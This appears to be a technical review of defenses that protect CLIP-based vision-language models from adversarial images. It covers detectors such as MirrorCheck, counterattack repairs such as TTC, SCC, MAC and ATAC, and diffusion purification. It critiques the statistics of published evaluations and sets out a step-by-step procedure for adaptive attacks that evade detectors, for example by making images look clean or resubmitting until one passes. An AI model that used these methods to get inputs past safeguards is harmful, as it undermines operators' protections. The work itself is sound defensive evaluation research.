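Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks that also optimize for consistency are effective against many detectors of adversarial images. The resulting images, which they call feature adversaries, match the internal representation of a different, natural image. MirrorCheck failed against an accidental version of this attack when the attacker had used the same encoder.

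The argument is stronger when the detector has many encoders, because the same small perturbation has to fool all of them. Even then, it is unclear how much the attacker's goals conflict. The embeddings from MirrorCheck's five CLIP encoders contain 3,328 numbers in total, while a photo at CLIP's usual input size has 150,528 pixel values the attacker can adjust. This gives the attacker a lot of freedom, but a perturbation budget of 8/255 removes much of it, and the number of encoders needed can't be determined from these counts alone. The attack on eight encoders mentioned earlier had twice that budget.

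The objective itself could also make the conflict look worse than it is. An untouched photo of a dog, correctly captioned, gives a regenerated picture of a dog and a low second distance. So the optimizer can improve the second part of the objective by letting the caption return to the correct one. Tramèr and colleagues warn against objectives like this, in which a better value doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack. If the photo were instead compared with a fixed picture generated from the target caption, returning to the correct caption would no longer lower the distance.

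Detectors that check whether models agree can run into a similar problem. If an attack on Multi-Shield only pushes the classifier and CLIP away from the right class, they might end up at two different wrong classes, and Multi-Shield would abstain. To avoid this, the attack has to push both towards the same wrong class.

### MirrorCheck's main adaptive test

In the current version of their paper, Fares and colleagues attack MirrorCheck with a joint objective. They use BPDA for the steps without gradients and EOT for the randomness, which are appropriate methods. The main result strongly favors the defense, with detection above 98% when it uses seven or more encoders.

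However, the test used only ten pairs of an image and a target caption. Suppose MirrorCheck caught all ten. If $p$ is its true detection rate against this attack, the chance of ten out of ten is $p^{10}$. The lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which that chance is 2.5%:

$$p^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

A detector that misses nearly a third of these attacks could therefore produce a perfect score on ten images without extraordinary luck. The same calculation shows how many images a test needs:

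| Attacked images, all caught | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 96.4% |
| 183 | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% |

Ten yes-or-no decisions can produce 90% or 100%, but nothing in between. A figure such as 98.5% would have to be an average over repeated checks of the same ten images, perhaps with new random noise or different encoders each time. Such repeats help measure how much the randomness matters, but they add very little information about other images, so the interval would still be wide.

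Even if MirrorCheck has a true detection rate of 98%, an attacker who can run a copy of it can make many candidate images and upload only one that passes. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of passing, 35 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. The number needed could be much higher, because real attempts on the same photo aren't independent and random encoders make the attacker's own check less reliable. A test that allows only one attempt per image doesn't measure the effect of repeated attempts.

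### MirrorCheck's appendix test

The appendix has a second test, with one to five encoders, and here MirrorCheck did much worse. The attacker knew all of the encoders, all but one or all but two, and used encoders from OpenCLIP in place of the unknown ones. The table gives detection accuracy, with the figures for one-time encoders (those with fresh noise in their weights) in brackets:

| Encoders in MirrorCheck | Attacker knows all | All but one | All but two |
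|---|---|---|---|
| One (ViT-B/32) | 0.55 (0.50) | 0.90 (0.90) | – |
| Two | 0.60 (0.70) | 0.70 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.90) |
| Three | 0.65 (0.75) | 0.65 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.80) |
| Four | 0.65 (0.75) | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.85 (0.85) |
| Five | 0.75 (0.85) | 0.75 (0.90) | 0.85 (0.80) |

The table doesn't give the number of images, but all 28 entries are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each came from 20 decisions. These could be on ten attacked and ten clean images, which would match the ten pairs in the main test. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 would also explain the pattern, but it would be an odd choice. With 20 decisions, the 95% interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.91 for an entry of 0.75, and 0.32 to 0.77 for 0.55. These intervals overlap a good deal, so although the figures rise steadily down the column, this test can't establish that five encoders are better than one against a fully informed attacker.

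The meaning of the accuracy figures also depends on the mix of images and the detection threshold. Suppose the test used equal numbers of attacked and clean images, as MirrorCheck's other tests did. If the detector still passed 90% of clean images, an accuracy of 0.55 would mean that it caught only 20% of the attacks, and 0.75 would mean 60%. If the researchers instead chose a new threshold after seeing the adaptive images, so that both error rates were equal, an accuracy of 0.55 would mean false alarms on 45% of clean images, and the detector would be unusable in either case.

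It is unclear whether one-time noise helps. With two or more encoders, the noise raised accuracy by 0.10 when the attacker knew all of them, which would be two decisions out of 20. With a single encoder, it lowered accuracy to 0.50, which is consistent with the earlier measurements of noise on ViT-B/32.

Keeping encoders secret seems to help more, but only if enough of them are hidden from the attacker. With one encoder, hiding it raised accuracy from 0.55 to 0.90. With three, four or five encoders and no noise, hiding one made no difference. A defender who relies on secrecy has to hide two or more encoders, which is difficult when there are only a few popular families of image encoders to choose from.

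The adaptive attack may also have been too weak. Against the single encoder ViT-B/32, the detector's accuracy was 55%. The ordinary transfer attack on UniDiffuser, which used the same encoder but no knowledge of MirrorCheck, had reduced it to 36.6%. An attack designed to beat the detector should do at least as well as one that was not. The difference could be due to chance, since there were so few images, or to different thresholds in the two tests. It could also arise if the second part of the objective pulled captions back towards the truth.

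The appendix results don't directly contradict the 98% in the main test, because the appendix stops at five encoders and the main result needs seven. Detection may keep improving as encoders are added. But the two tests cover so few images that a defender can't tell whether the sixth and seventh encoders made a mediocre detector excellent or whether the result on the ten pairs was luck.

### How well the adaptive images worked as attacks

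Fares and colleagues also checked whether the adaptive images still produced the caption that the attacker wanted. They used CLIP's text encoders to measure the similarity between the target captions and UniDiffuser's captions. The average similarity was 0.73 for the ordinary transfer attack and between 0.60 and 0.67 for the adaptive attacks, depending on how many image encoders they were designed to fool. The researchers take the lower scores as a sign that evading MirrorCheck makes an attack less successful.

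For this particular attack, that seems right. An attacker who needs one exact sentence would find the adaptive images less useful.

But the figures fit the conflict argument less well than they seem to. If each added encoder took up more of the perturbation budget, it should have moved the captions further from the target. Instead, the score was 0.60 with one encoder, 0.61 with two, 0.66 with three, 0.67 with four and 0.64 with five. The extra encoders probably also helped to fool the captioning model, just as transfer attacks benefit from several surrogates. The biggest loss came from adding the second part of the objective at all, which could again be due to a fault in the objective.

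A caption score of 0.64 is also hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include scores for captions of unattacked images against the same targets. If those scores were around 0.6, the adaptive attack mostly failed, but if they were around 0.4, it still moved the captions most of the way toward the targets. A caption that names the false objects the attacker wanted, but in different words, may be good enough for the attacker.

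The averages could also fit two different outcomes. Most adaptive images may have had a moderately false caption and a moderately good consistency score. Or some may have had the false caption and been easy to catch, while others evaded MirrorCheck only because their captions had become true again. In the second case, hardly any attacks may have succeeded, and the low accuracies in the appendix would understate the detector's performance. A count of images that had a false caption and also passed the check would distinguish these cases, and it would have been easy to make from the same data.

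### Tests by other teams

No independent team seems to have published an attack on MirrorCheck, but two papers on other detectors run it as a baseline. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares it with CIDER, JailGuard and others on images from existing jailbreak methods. *VLMShield* compares running times and lists MirrorCheck at 3.19 seconds, which suggests that the original 15 seconds was avoidable. Both papers are useful as outside reimplementations, but neither tests MirrorCheck against an adaptive attack, since the first uses existing jailbreaks and the adaptive attacks in *VLMShield* target that paper's own detector.

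Attacks that a detector hasn't seen before are an easier test than attacks that also optimize for consistency, but detectors can fail that test too. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* trained detectors on an older attack and tested them on two newer, stronger ones. A baseline that compares internal activations caught almost none of the new attacks on one dataset. SAEgis, the paper's own detector, also did much worse when it read the layer that connects the vision encoder to the language model.

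The detector held up when it read the earliest layer of the vision encoder instead. The researchers tried that layer in this test only after the other one had failed, so the result needs to be confirmed on an attack that didn't influence the choice. The attacks in this test also were not designed to suppress the features the detector relies on, as an informed attacker's would be.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their own detector adaptively, as did the Multi-Shield team, and both reported large drops in performance. They deserve credit for publishing these results, which are more informative than a 98% score based on ten images.

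### A procedure for testing a consistency detector

The following order puts the tests that take the least work first, so that a weak detector fails early. This order adapts the advice of Tramèr and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues to detectors that compare images with text.

1. Write down what the attacker knows and what counts as success. A strict test gives the attacker the captioning model, generator, encoders and threshold, but not the random draws. Success means a false caption and no alarm on the same image, within a stated budget.

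2. Set the threshold on clean images and then leave it alone. If it moves after the attacks arrive, the test no longer measures the system that the defender will run.

3. Run an ordinary attack that happens to use the detector's own encoders. This needs no new code, and it would have exposed MirrorCheck's blind spot with ViT-B/32.

4. Attack the comparison by itself. Leave out the captioning model and see whether a small perturbation can make a photo match a fixed, unrelated picture under all of the detector's encoders. If it can, a complicated attack on the rest of the system may be unnecessary.

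5. Attack the whole system with the simplest objective that covers both goals. Use BPDA only for steps that block the gradient, and check that the substitute behaves like the real step. Average over random draws, try several weights, and keep adding steps until the success rate stops rising. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defense.

6. Run a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack on a smaller set of images, starting both from clean images and from the near misses of step 5.

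7. Raise the budget until the defense fails. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the dog photo with a picture of tools. The caption and the image then agree, and the detector should pass it about as often as any clean picture of tools. If it still seems to stop most attacks, there is a fault in the test.

8. Repeat the strongest attack on several hundred images, with more than one attempt for each. With 400 images, the margin of error is about five percentage points at worst. Report how many images met both conditions, next to the false positive rate at the same threshold, and publish the attacked images so that others can check them.

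Step 5 will take most of the time, and running a standard package isn't enough. With CIDER, for example, it would mean optimizing over the 350 denoising steps. A repair method needs much the same test, but measured by robust accuracy instead of the number of missed attacks.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that point to obfuscated gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which probably means that the iterative attack got stuck.
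- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could have used the same method.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial images where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

In MirrorCheck's results, an attack without knowledge of the detector did better than the one designed to evade it, which is close to the second sign. The evidence is too limited to be sure, but rerunning the comparison on a few hundred images with the same threshold would show whether the difference is real.

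Tests of consistency detectors also need to check whether the adaptive images still have false captions, since an attack that no longer produces a false caption will evade the detector without doing any harm. They should also check whether accuracy falls steadily as the attacker learns more. In the appendix test with five one-time encoders, accuracy was 0.90 against an attacker who knew four of them but 0.80 against one who knew only three. Knowing less shouldn't help an attacker, so a result like that usually means that the sample is too small or the attack is unreliable.

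A test can show none of the five classic signs of obfuscated gradients and still be wrong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as proof that a defense was sound, even though the five signs don't cover every case. They focus on defenses that add random noise inside the network, as MirrorCheck's one-time encoders do.

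## Repairing the image with a counter-perturbation

A defender can try to repair an attacked image instead of only flagging it. One way is a counterattack, a second perturbation meant to undo the attacker's. The counterattacks below all protect CLIP when it classifies images, and none of them change its weights. The fastest take a few hundredths of a second per image, so a defender can run them on every input.

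### How TTC works

Test-time counterattacks (TTC), the method of Xing and colleagues, rely on an odd property of attacked images. Faint random noise moves the CLIP embedding of a clean image by some distance, but it moves the embedding of an attacked image much less. Xing and colleagues call this false stability. TTC measures it as the distance moved divided by the length of the original embedding:

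$$\tau = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Here $f$ is CLIP's image encoder, $x$ is the image and $n$ is the noise. If the embedding has a length of 10 and the noise moves it by 1, $\tau$ is 0.1. TTC treats a value below 0.2 as a sign of attack, a threshold that Xing and colleagues chose using clean images only. It then looks for the perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is now:

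$$\delta_{\text{ttc}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{ttc}}} \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|$$

The full procedure is as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is 0.2 or more, stop and classify the noisy image.
3. Otherwise, start from that noise and take a few PGD steps, each of which moves the embedding further from its original position. Keep the total change within 4/255.
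4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight. With two steps, the starting noise gets about 2% of the weight, the first step 12% and the second 87%.
5. Add the result to the image and let CLIP match it to the class prompts.

Xing and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for false stability, but it doesn't establish that attacked images should move less than clean ones. An attack follows the directions in which the embedding is most sensitive to pixel changes, and random noise hardly points in those directions. However, random noise would miss the most sensitive directions of a clean image too. Their measurements are better evidence, since they averaged $\tau$ over 100 images from each of 16 datasets and found that faint noise moved the attacked images unusually little.

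### Counterattacks that use the class texts

TTC moves the image using the image's own embedding as the anchor. It uses text only at the end, when CLIP compares the repaired image with the class prompts. A wrong text therefore can't misdirect the counterattack, but nothing steers it towards the right class either. If an attacked image of a dog is classified as "cat", moving its embedding away from "cat" could bring it to "fox" as easily as to "dog".

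Xing and colleagues compared TTC with two older defenses, which they adapted to CLIP by using the class texts. **Anti-adversary** finds the class text closest to the image and moves the image even closer to it. This makes sense if CLIP's first answer is right but uncertain. After a successful attack, though, the closest text is wrong, and in a targeted attack it is the one the attacker chose.

**Hedge Defense** perturbs the image to raise the classification loss for all classes at once, so it doesn't depend on any single text. It relies on the finding that the loss surface is smoother around the true class, so the same perturbation should harm the true class less than the others. However, the method was designed for adversarially trained models, and ordinary CLIP may not have this property.

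The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets, in percent. The attacker used ten steps of PGD and knew CLIP's weights but not what the defender would do to the image.

| Defense | Attacked, 1/255 | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 61.5 | 0.1 | 61.5 |
| Random noise | 3.9 | 61.6 | 0.1 | 61.6 |
| Anti-adversary | 12.0 | 57.4 | 0.5 | 57.3 |
| Hedge Defense | 13.8 | 56.6 | 1.2 | 56.6 |
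| Averaging nine crops and flips | 33.3 | 61.8 | 7.8 | 61.8 |
| TTC | 39.2 | 59.8 | 20.6 | 56.0 |

The clean column for TTC changes because it took two steps against the weaker attack and five against the stronger one.

Anti-adversary surprisingly helps even though the closest text is wrong for 97% of the attacked images. Its steps may be so coarse compared with a 1/255 attack that they disrupt the attacker's perturbation before they can reinforce its effect. The benefit almost disappears against a 4/255 attack.

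Hedge Defense's small lead over Anti-adversary comes entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with only two classes. CLIP scores 52% on clean PCAM images, about the same as guessing. On attacked PCAM images, Hedge Defense scores 44.7% and Anti-adversary 5.0%, but over the other 15 datasets Hedge Defense averages 11.7% and Anti-adversary 12.5%. PCAM also raises TTC's average, though proportionally less. Without PCAM, TTC's average at 4/255 falls from 20.6% to 18.8%.

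The simplest competitor to TTC, averaging CLIP's answers over nine cropped and flipped views, was also the strongest. At 1/255 it recovered most of the accuracy that TTC did, and it didn't harm clean accuracy. But its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of four points, and it did much worse than TTC at 4/255.

### The cost to clean images

TTC loses under two points of accuracy on clean images on average, but the loss varies widely across datasets. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. Random noise alone left it at 59.3%, so counterattacks on clean images caused nearly all of the drop. On CIFAR-10, TTC's clean accuracy was the same as with random noise, which suggests that almost no clean image there triggered a counterattack.

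The same threshold of 0.2 was too low for many attacked CIFAR-10 images. Raising it to 0.4 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 from 28.8% to 52.4%. But across all 16 datasets, the same change raised robust accuracy only from 39.2% to 44.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%. A defender who knows what kind of images to expect should therefore tune the threshold on images of that kind.

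The number of steps is harder to choose. Stronger attacks need more steps, but the defender doesn't know whether an image has been attacked, or how strongly. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps if the attack is unknown. The 20.6% result at 4/255 used five steps, so it applies only if the defender has prepared for a strong attack.

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On ImageNet at 4/255, TTC raised accuracy on attacked images by 12.7 points and lowered it on clean ones by 25.7, so overall accuracy would improve only if more than about two-thirds of the images were attacked. With two steps against a 1/255 attack, average accuracy over the 16 datasets would improve if more than about 5% were attacked. These thresholds assume that all errors are equally bad, but a defender may care more about those caused by attacks.

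TTC also improves versions of CLIP that have been adversarially fine-tuned, meaning retrained on attacked images, but usually only slightly. It added two to three points at 1/255 to two fine-tuned versions and 13.9 points to a third, FARE. Fine-tuning makes the encoder much less sensitive to small pixel changes, so the counterattack has less effect.

### A counterattack guided by text

In *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) found that TTC often moves an image towards the text of another wrong class. Their method, SCC, steers the counterattack towards one text and away from another.

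SCC can't simply aim at the closest class text, for the reason that Anti-adversary fails. It first runs a short TTC counterattack as a warm-up and makes several altered copies of the result. CLIP computes class probabilities for each copy, and SCC averages them and sharpens the average, so that likely classes gain weight and unlikely ones lose it. Suppose the average is 60% dog, 30% wolf and 10% cat. Squaring these values and rescaling them gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. SCC then mixes the class texts in those proportions:

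$$t_{\text{soft}} = \sum_k q_k\, t_k$$

where $t_k$ is the text embedding of class $k$ and $q_k$ is its sharpened probability. In this example, the target is mostly "dog" with some "wolf". Starting again from the image it received, SCC uses PGD to look for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, t_{\text{soft}}\big) \;-\; \max_{k \ne \hat y} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, t_k\big)$$

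where $\hat y$ is the top class after the warm-up. The first term pulls the image towards the mixed text. The second pushes it away from its strongest rival, here probably "wolf". Finally, SCC makes flipped and slightly noisy copies of the repaired image and averages CLIP's scores for them.

At 1/255, SCC reached 51.7% robust accuracy over the same 16 datasets, compared with 39.2% for TTC. Its accuracy on clean images also fell less, to 60.2% on average and 56.0% on ImageNet. These results don't show how much of the improvement is due to text, because SCC also averages over several views, which helped even without a counterattack.

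The repair depends on the warm-up. If the warm-up leaves the dog photo closest to "wolf", SCC will pull the photo towards "wolf" and may push it away from "dog". Liu and colleagues prove that their optimization increases the gap between the target text and the strongest competing text, up to a small error term, but this also holds when the target is wrong. Mixing several texts reduces the risk because a close second choice keeps some influence on the target, though sharpening weakens that influence.

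SCC's target can only be a mixture of the defender's class texts, so this kind of counterattack can't recover the correct class if it isn't among them.

### Searching in more directions

Other researchers kept TTC's objective and changed how it searches. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, argue that TTC's steps explore too narrow a region, because they always follow the gradient of a distance that is only loosely related to the attacker's goal. Their method, DOC, adds a random sideways movement to each step. If $g$ is the gradient, scaled to length 1, and $r$ is a random vector, DOC removes the part of $r$ that lies along $g$. It scales what is left, $u$, to length 1 and adds some of it to the gradient:

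$$u = r - (r \cdot g)\,g, \qquad d = g + \lambda\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

The direction $d$ still increases the distance, but $\lambda$ sets the size of its sideways component. DOC combines each direction with those of earlier steps so the search doesn't change direction too abruptly.

Against PGD at 4/255, DOC had 31.0% robust accuracy over the 16 datasets, compared with 21.2% for TTC. The wider search accounts for nearly all of the gain. Adding it alone to TTC raised robust accuracy from 21.4% to 31.8%, while adding only DOC's new test for attacked images raised it to 23.4%. The new test mainly protected clean images, where average accuracy rose from 55.7% to 58.2%. On ImageNet, however, clean accuracy still fell from 59.7% to 41.9%.

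Anyone implementing DOC should be careful with that test, because the paper's text and formula contradict each other. The test averages the change in the embedding's direction over several noisy copies and uses the result to set the strength of the counterattack. The text describes a large change as a sign of attack, but the formula makes the counterattack weaker as the change grows, which is consistent with false stability.

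### Using more than one view

In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) evaluated the noise test on 20 datasets and found that it doesn't reliably track the strength of an attack. On ImageNet-S, a collection of sketches, the noise moved attacked embeddings more as the attack budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255, then less at 8/255.

Their method, MAC, slightly rotates, shifts or rescales the image instead, and sometimes also blurs it or changes its colours. Under these changes, attacked images move *more* than clean ones, and the movement grows steadily with the attack's strength. This doesn't contradict false stability, because rotating a picture disturbs it very differently from adding faint noise.

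By default, MAC uses two views, the original image and one altered copy. It runs a TTC-style counterattack on each view and multiplies the resulting perturbation by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on how far the view's embedding moves when MAC alters the view again. It is 0.5 when the embedding moves by 0.7 times its length, about 0.12 at 0.68 and about 0.88 at 0.72, so it works almost like an on-off switch. MAC then averages CLIP's scores for the two views.

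Under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, MAC kept 45.2% robust accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 6.8% for TTC. MAC's clean accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as undefended CLIP's, and on ImageNet it fell by half a point.

The comparison is probably unfair to TTC. Kim and Um ran competing methods with their default settings, which for TTC would mean two steps, although Xing and colleagues used five at this budget. TTC's clean accuracy on ImageNet also suggests two steps. It was 51.8% in Kim and Um's tests, close to the 49.4% that Xing and colleagues measured with two steps and far from the 34.0% they measured with five. On five other datasets, Kim and Um used the published five-step figures for TTC, and MAC's lead was much smaller, at 36.8% to 23.9%.

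MAC relies heavily on geometric changes. When Kim and Um left out rotation, shifting and rescaling, robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 6.0%, whereas leaving out any other kind of change lowered it by less than three points. Part of the drop may be due to the threshold of 0.7, because blur and colour changes alone may rarely move an embedding that far, in which case MAC would rarely counterattack.

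### Correcting the embedding with altered copies

A defender can also change the embedding directly instead of using a counterattack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes one such method, AOM, which averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of the image and moves the image's embedding towards that average in a single step. CLIPure, which the next section covers, also works on the embedding.

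Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, use five altered copies, made by flipping the image and rotating it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. They compute the difference, or drift, between the embedding of the image and that of each copy:

$$d_i = f(x) - f(x_i), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i$$

For a clean image, the drifts point in various directions. For an attacked one, they point in much the same direction, because every alteration weakens the same perturbation. ATAC measures the average cosine similarity between the drifts and their mean, and corrects the embedding only if this is above 0.85. The printed correction is

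$$f^* = f(x) + 7\,\bar d$$

This formula moves the embedding away from the altered copies. That contradicts Su and Balogh's explanation, in which the copies are closer to the right answer, so the sign is probably a misprint. An implementer should try both signs.

ATAC needs no gradients. Su and Balogh report that it takes 18.4 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 20.7 for TTC and 3.6 for undefended CLIP. As with MAC, robust accuracy depends heavily on the choice of alteration. It dropped from 76.6% to 2.7% on five datasets when colour changes replaced flips and rotations.

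ATAC's robust accuracy over 13 datasets was 80.9% against ten-step PGD at 4/255, compared with 19.7% for TTC. ATAC's accuracy on clean images was only 60.2%.

### Why ATAC does better on attacked images

A defense shouldn't be more accurate under attack than on clean images. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can choose to change nothing, so if CLIP gets 40% of clean images wrong, its true robust accuracy can't be above 60%. A higher measured figure means the attack in the test was less effective than leaving the images unchanged.

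Su and Balogh have a convincing explanation. An untargeted attack tries to make the true label less probable, and the easiest way is to push the embedding directly away from the true class. The perturbation therefore contains a clue to the right answer, which ATAC finds by reversing the push.

The two-number embeddings from earlier show how this can correct even an image that CLIP gets wrong when it is clean. Suppose a dog photo has the embedding (4, 3), so CLIP calls it a cat. The attacker knows that the label is "dog" and pushes the embedding further from that text, to (5, 2). Rotating the photo undoes half of the push, so the copies lie around (4.5, 2.5). If ATAC goes seven times as far in that direction, it arrives at

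$$(5, 2) + 7\,(-0.5,\; 0.5) = (1.5,\; 5.5)$$

The cosine similarity is now 0.99 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.61 with "a photo of a cat". CLIP classifies the attacked photo correctly, although it misclassified the clean one.

This fits the results on datasets that are difficult for CLIP. On a set of aircraft models, ATAC's accuracy was 19.7% on clean images and 50.0% on attacked ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photo was taken, it was 16.5% on clean images and 65.6% on attacked ones. It also explains why ATAC did better when the attacker had a larger budget. Its average robust accuracy was 60.0% at 1/255 and 80.9% at 4/255, and on six datasets it rose from 81.4% at 4/255 to 88.7% at 127.5/255. Athalye and colleagues consider this kind of increase a warning sign of a faulty test.

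Su and Balogh tested the explanation with attacks that reveal less about the true label. These are the averages over six datasets, on which ATAC's clean accuracy was about 58%:

| Attack at 4/255 | Robust accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary untargeted PGD | 81.4% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong answer | 54.1% |
| Moving the embedding as far as possible, without using the label | 37.5% |
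| Targeted PGD | 35.4% |

A targeted attack pulls the embedding towards a chosen wrong class, so reversing it doesn't necessarily lead back to the right one. ATAC still scored 88.2% on STL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, but its score on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, fell from 86.3% to 18.0%. Su and Balogh point out that ATAC still does about as well as its competitors or better, but the competitors' scores are for untargeted attacks, so they aren't directly comparable.

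ATAC's 60.2% against AutoAttack at 4/255 may not be stronger evidence, even though AutoAttack includes targeted attacks. AutoAttack normally tries its later attacks only on images that the earlier ones failed to fool. If Su and Balogh ran it on CLIP without ATAC, the untargeted attack at the start would have fooled almost every image, and the targeted ones would hardly have been used.

Other repairs probably benefit from the same clue. On PCAM, SCC scored 54.4% on clean images and 70.0% on attacked ones. PCAM has only two classes, so an attack that always produces the wrong answer reveals the right one. A larger version of CLIP with MAC scored 28.0% on clean aircraft images and 31.3% on attacked ones, which Kim and Um take as a sign of exceptional robustness.

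### Attackers who know about the repair

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have defeated earlier test-time defenses, and they describe one for TTC. The attacker writes the whole repair as a function, $\varphi(x) = x + \delta_{\text{ttc}}(x)$, and looks for an image that CLIP still misclassifies afterwards:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(\varphi(x')),\, y\big)$$

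where $L$ is the classification loss and $y$ is the true class. Computing the full counterattack at every step would be slow, so they suggest approximating it with a single step. They give no results for this attack.

Su and Balogh ran adaptive attacks on both TTC and ATAC, using two strategies. The first lets the repair happen and optimizes the image so that CLIP misclassifies the repaired version. The second optimizes the image to look clean, so that the defense leaves it unchanged and ordinary CLIP misclassifies it. Both repairs switch on abruptly at a threshold, which gives no useful gradient, so Su and Balogh replaced the switch with a steep but smooth curve.

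Attacks that let the repair happen worked better against both defenses. The table includes Kim and Um's adaptive attack on MAC, but they ran it on different datasets, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. All attacks used a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Defense | Datasets | Clean accuracy | Attacker unaware of the defense | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 6 | 54.7% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
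| ATAC | 6 | 57.3% | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| MAC | 10 | 58.7% | 45.2% | 17.5% |

Attacks designed to make adversarial images look clean reduced accuracy to 2.8% with TTC and 24.3% with ATAC. Su and Balogh suggest that looking clean is harder against ATAC because an untargeted attack naturally produces the consistent drifts that trigger its correction.

All of the adaptive scores on single datasets are multiples of 1/240, so Su and Balogh probably used about 240 images from each. That is enough to establish drops of this size. But the attack took only ten steps, and a longer one might reduce the 7.2% further. Su and Balogh count the extra computing time as an advantage of ATAC, but an increase from 0.15 to 0.65 seconds per image wouldn't deter an attacker.

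PMG-AFT, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on images attacked at 4/255, averages 7.6% on the same six datasets under ordinary PGD. It has no separate repair step to hide from the attacker, so the attacker in this test already has full knowledge of the defense. ATAC is therefore about as robust as fine-tuning against an informed attacker. It also needs no training and keeps 57.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 34.1% for PMG-AFT. A defender may reasonably prefer ATAC for those reasons, but not because of the 76.7%.

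MAC's 17.5% should be treated with more caution. Kim and Um correctly ran the full defense at every step of the attack and averaged over its random views, but they computed the gradient as if the defense left the image unchanged. That shortcut is reasonable for mild image compression, but a counterattack is designed to move the embedding a long way. An attack that used Xing and colleagues' one-step approximation would model MAC more closely and might succeed more often.

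Kim and Um also tested competing methods with their attack on MAC. One of them, R-TPT, which adjusts the class prompts for each image, kept 36.2%, twice as much as MAC. R-TPT might still fail against an attack designed for it.

SCC's 51.7% appears to be for an attacker unaware of the defense, since the same comparison gives TTC 39.2%, the figure from Xing and colleagues' own tests. An attacker who knew about SCC would probably concentrate on the warm-up. If the image and its flipped and noisy copies still match the wrong class after that stage, SCC will choose the wrong text as its target and move the image closer to it for the rest of the counterattack.

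## Moving the image or its embedding towards a text

SCC can push an image towards the wrong text, but its counterattack changes each pixel too little to redraw the scene. Image generators are better at removing a perturbation because they can redraw the scene, but this also means a false guiding text can do more damage by putting false content into the picture.

### Covering the perturbation with noise

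Most repairs of this kind build on DiffPure, a method from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) that uses no text. DiffPure adds random noise to the image it receives, and a diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps. The model learned from clean images, so it should rebuild a clean image. After $t$ steps of added noise, the image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

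where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise builds up. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where a perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.063. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9, the perturbation shrinks to 0.06 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. The diffusion model can then hardly distinguish the perturbation from the noise, so it tends to remove both.

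The defender has to choose how much noise to add. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the picture's content. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) illustrates the second problem with an image that a purifier failed to repair. The classifier's confidence in the true class declined during the repair and collapsed after about 90 steps, leaving the attacker's class ranked highest.

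Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, list DiffPure's robust accuracy under AutoAttack as 71.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 44.4% on ImageNet at 4/255. Its clean accuracy was 90.1% and 71.2%, respectively. DiffPure's developers tested it against attackers who knew about the defense, computing gradients through the whole repair, but these figures are still best treated as upper limits. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduces an attack designed to overcome vanishing gradients, randomness and other difficulties that had held back earlier attacks, and reports that it works against diffusion-based purifiers.

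DiffPure is also slow. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it took 2.2 seconds for each tiny CIFAR-10 image, about 6,000 times as long as classifying the image with CLIP. Its developers say it can't handle corruptions that involve colour, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

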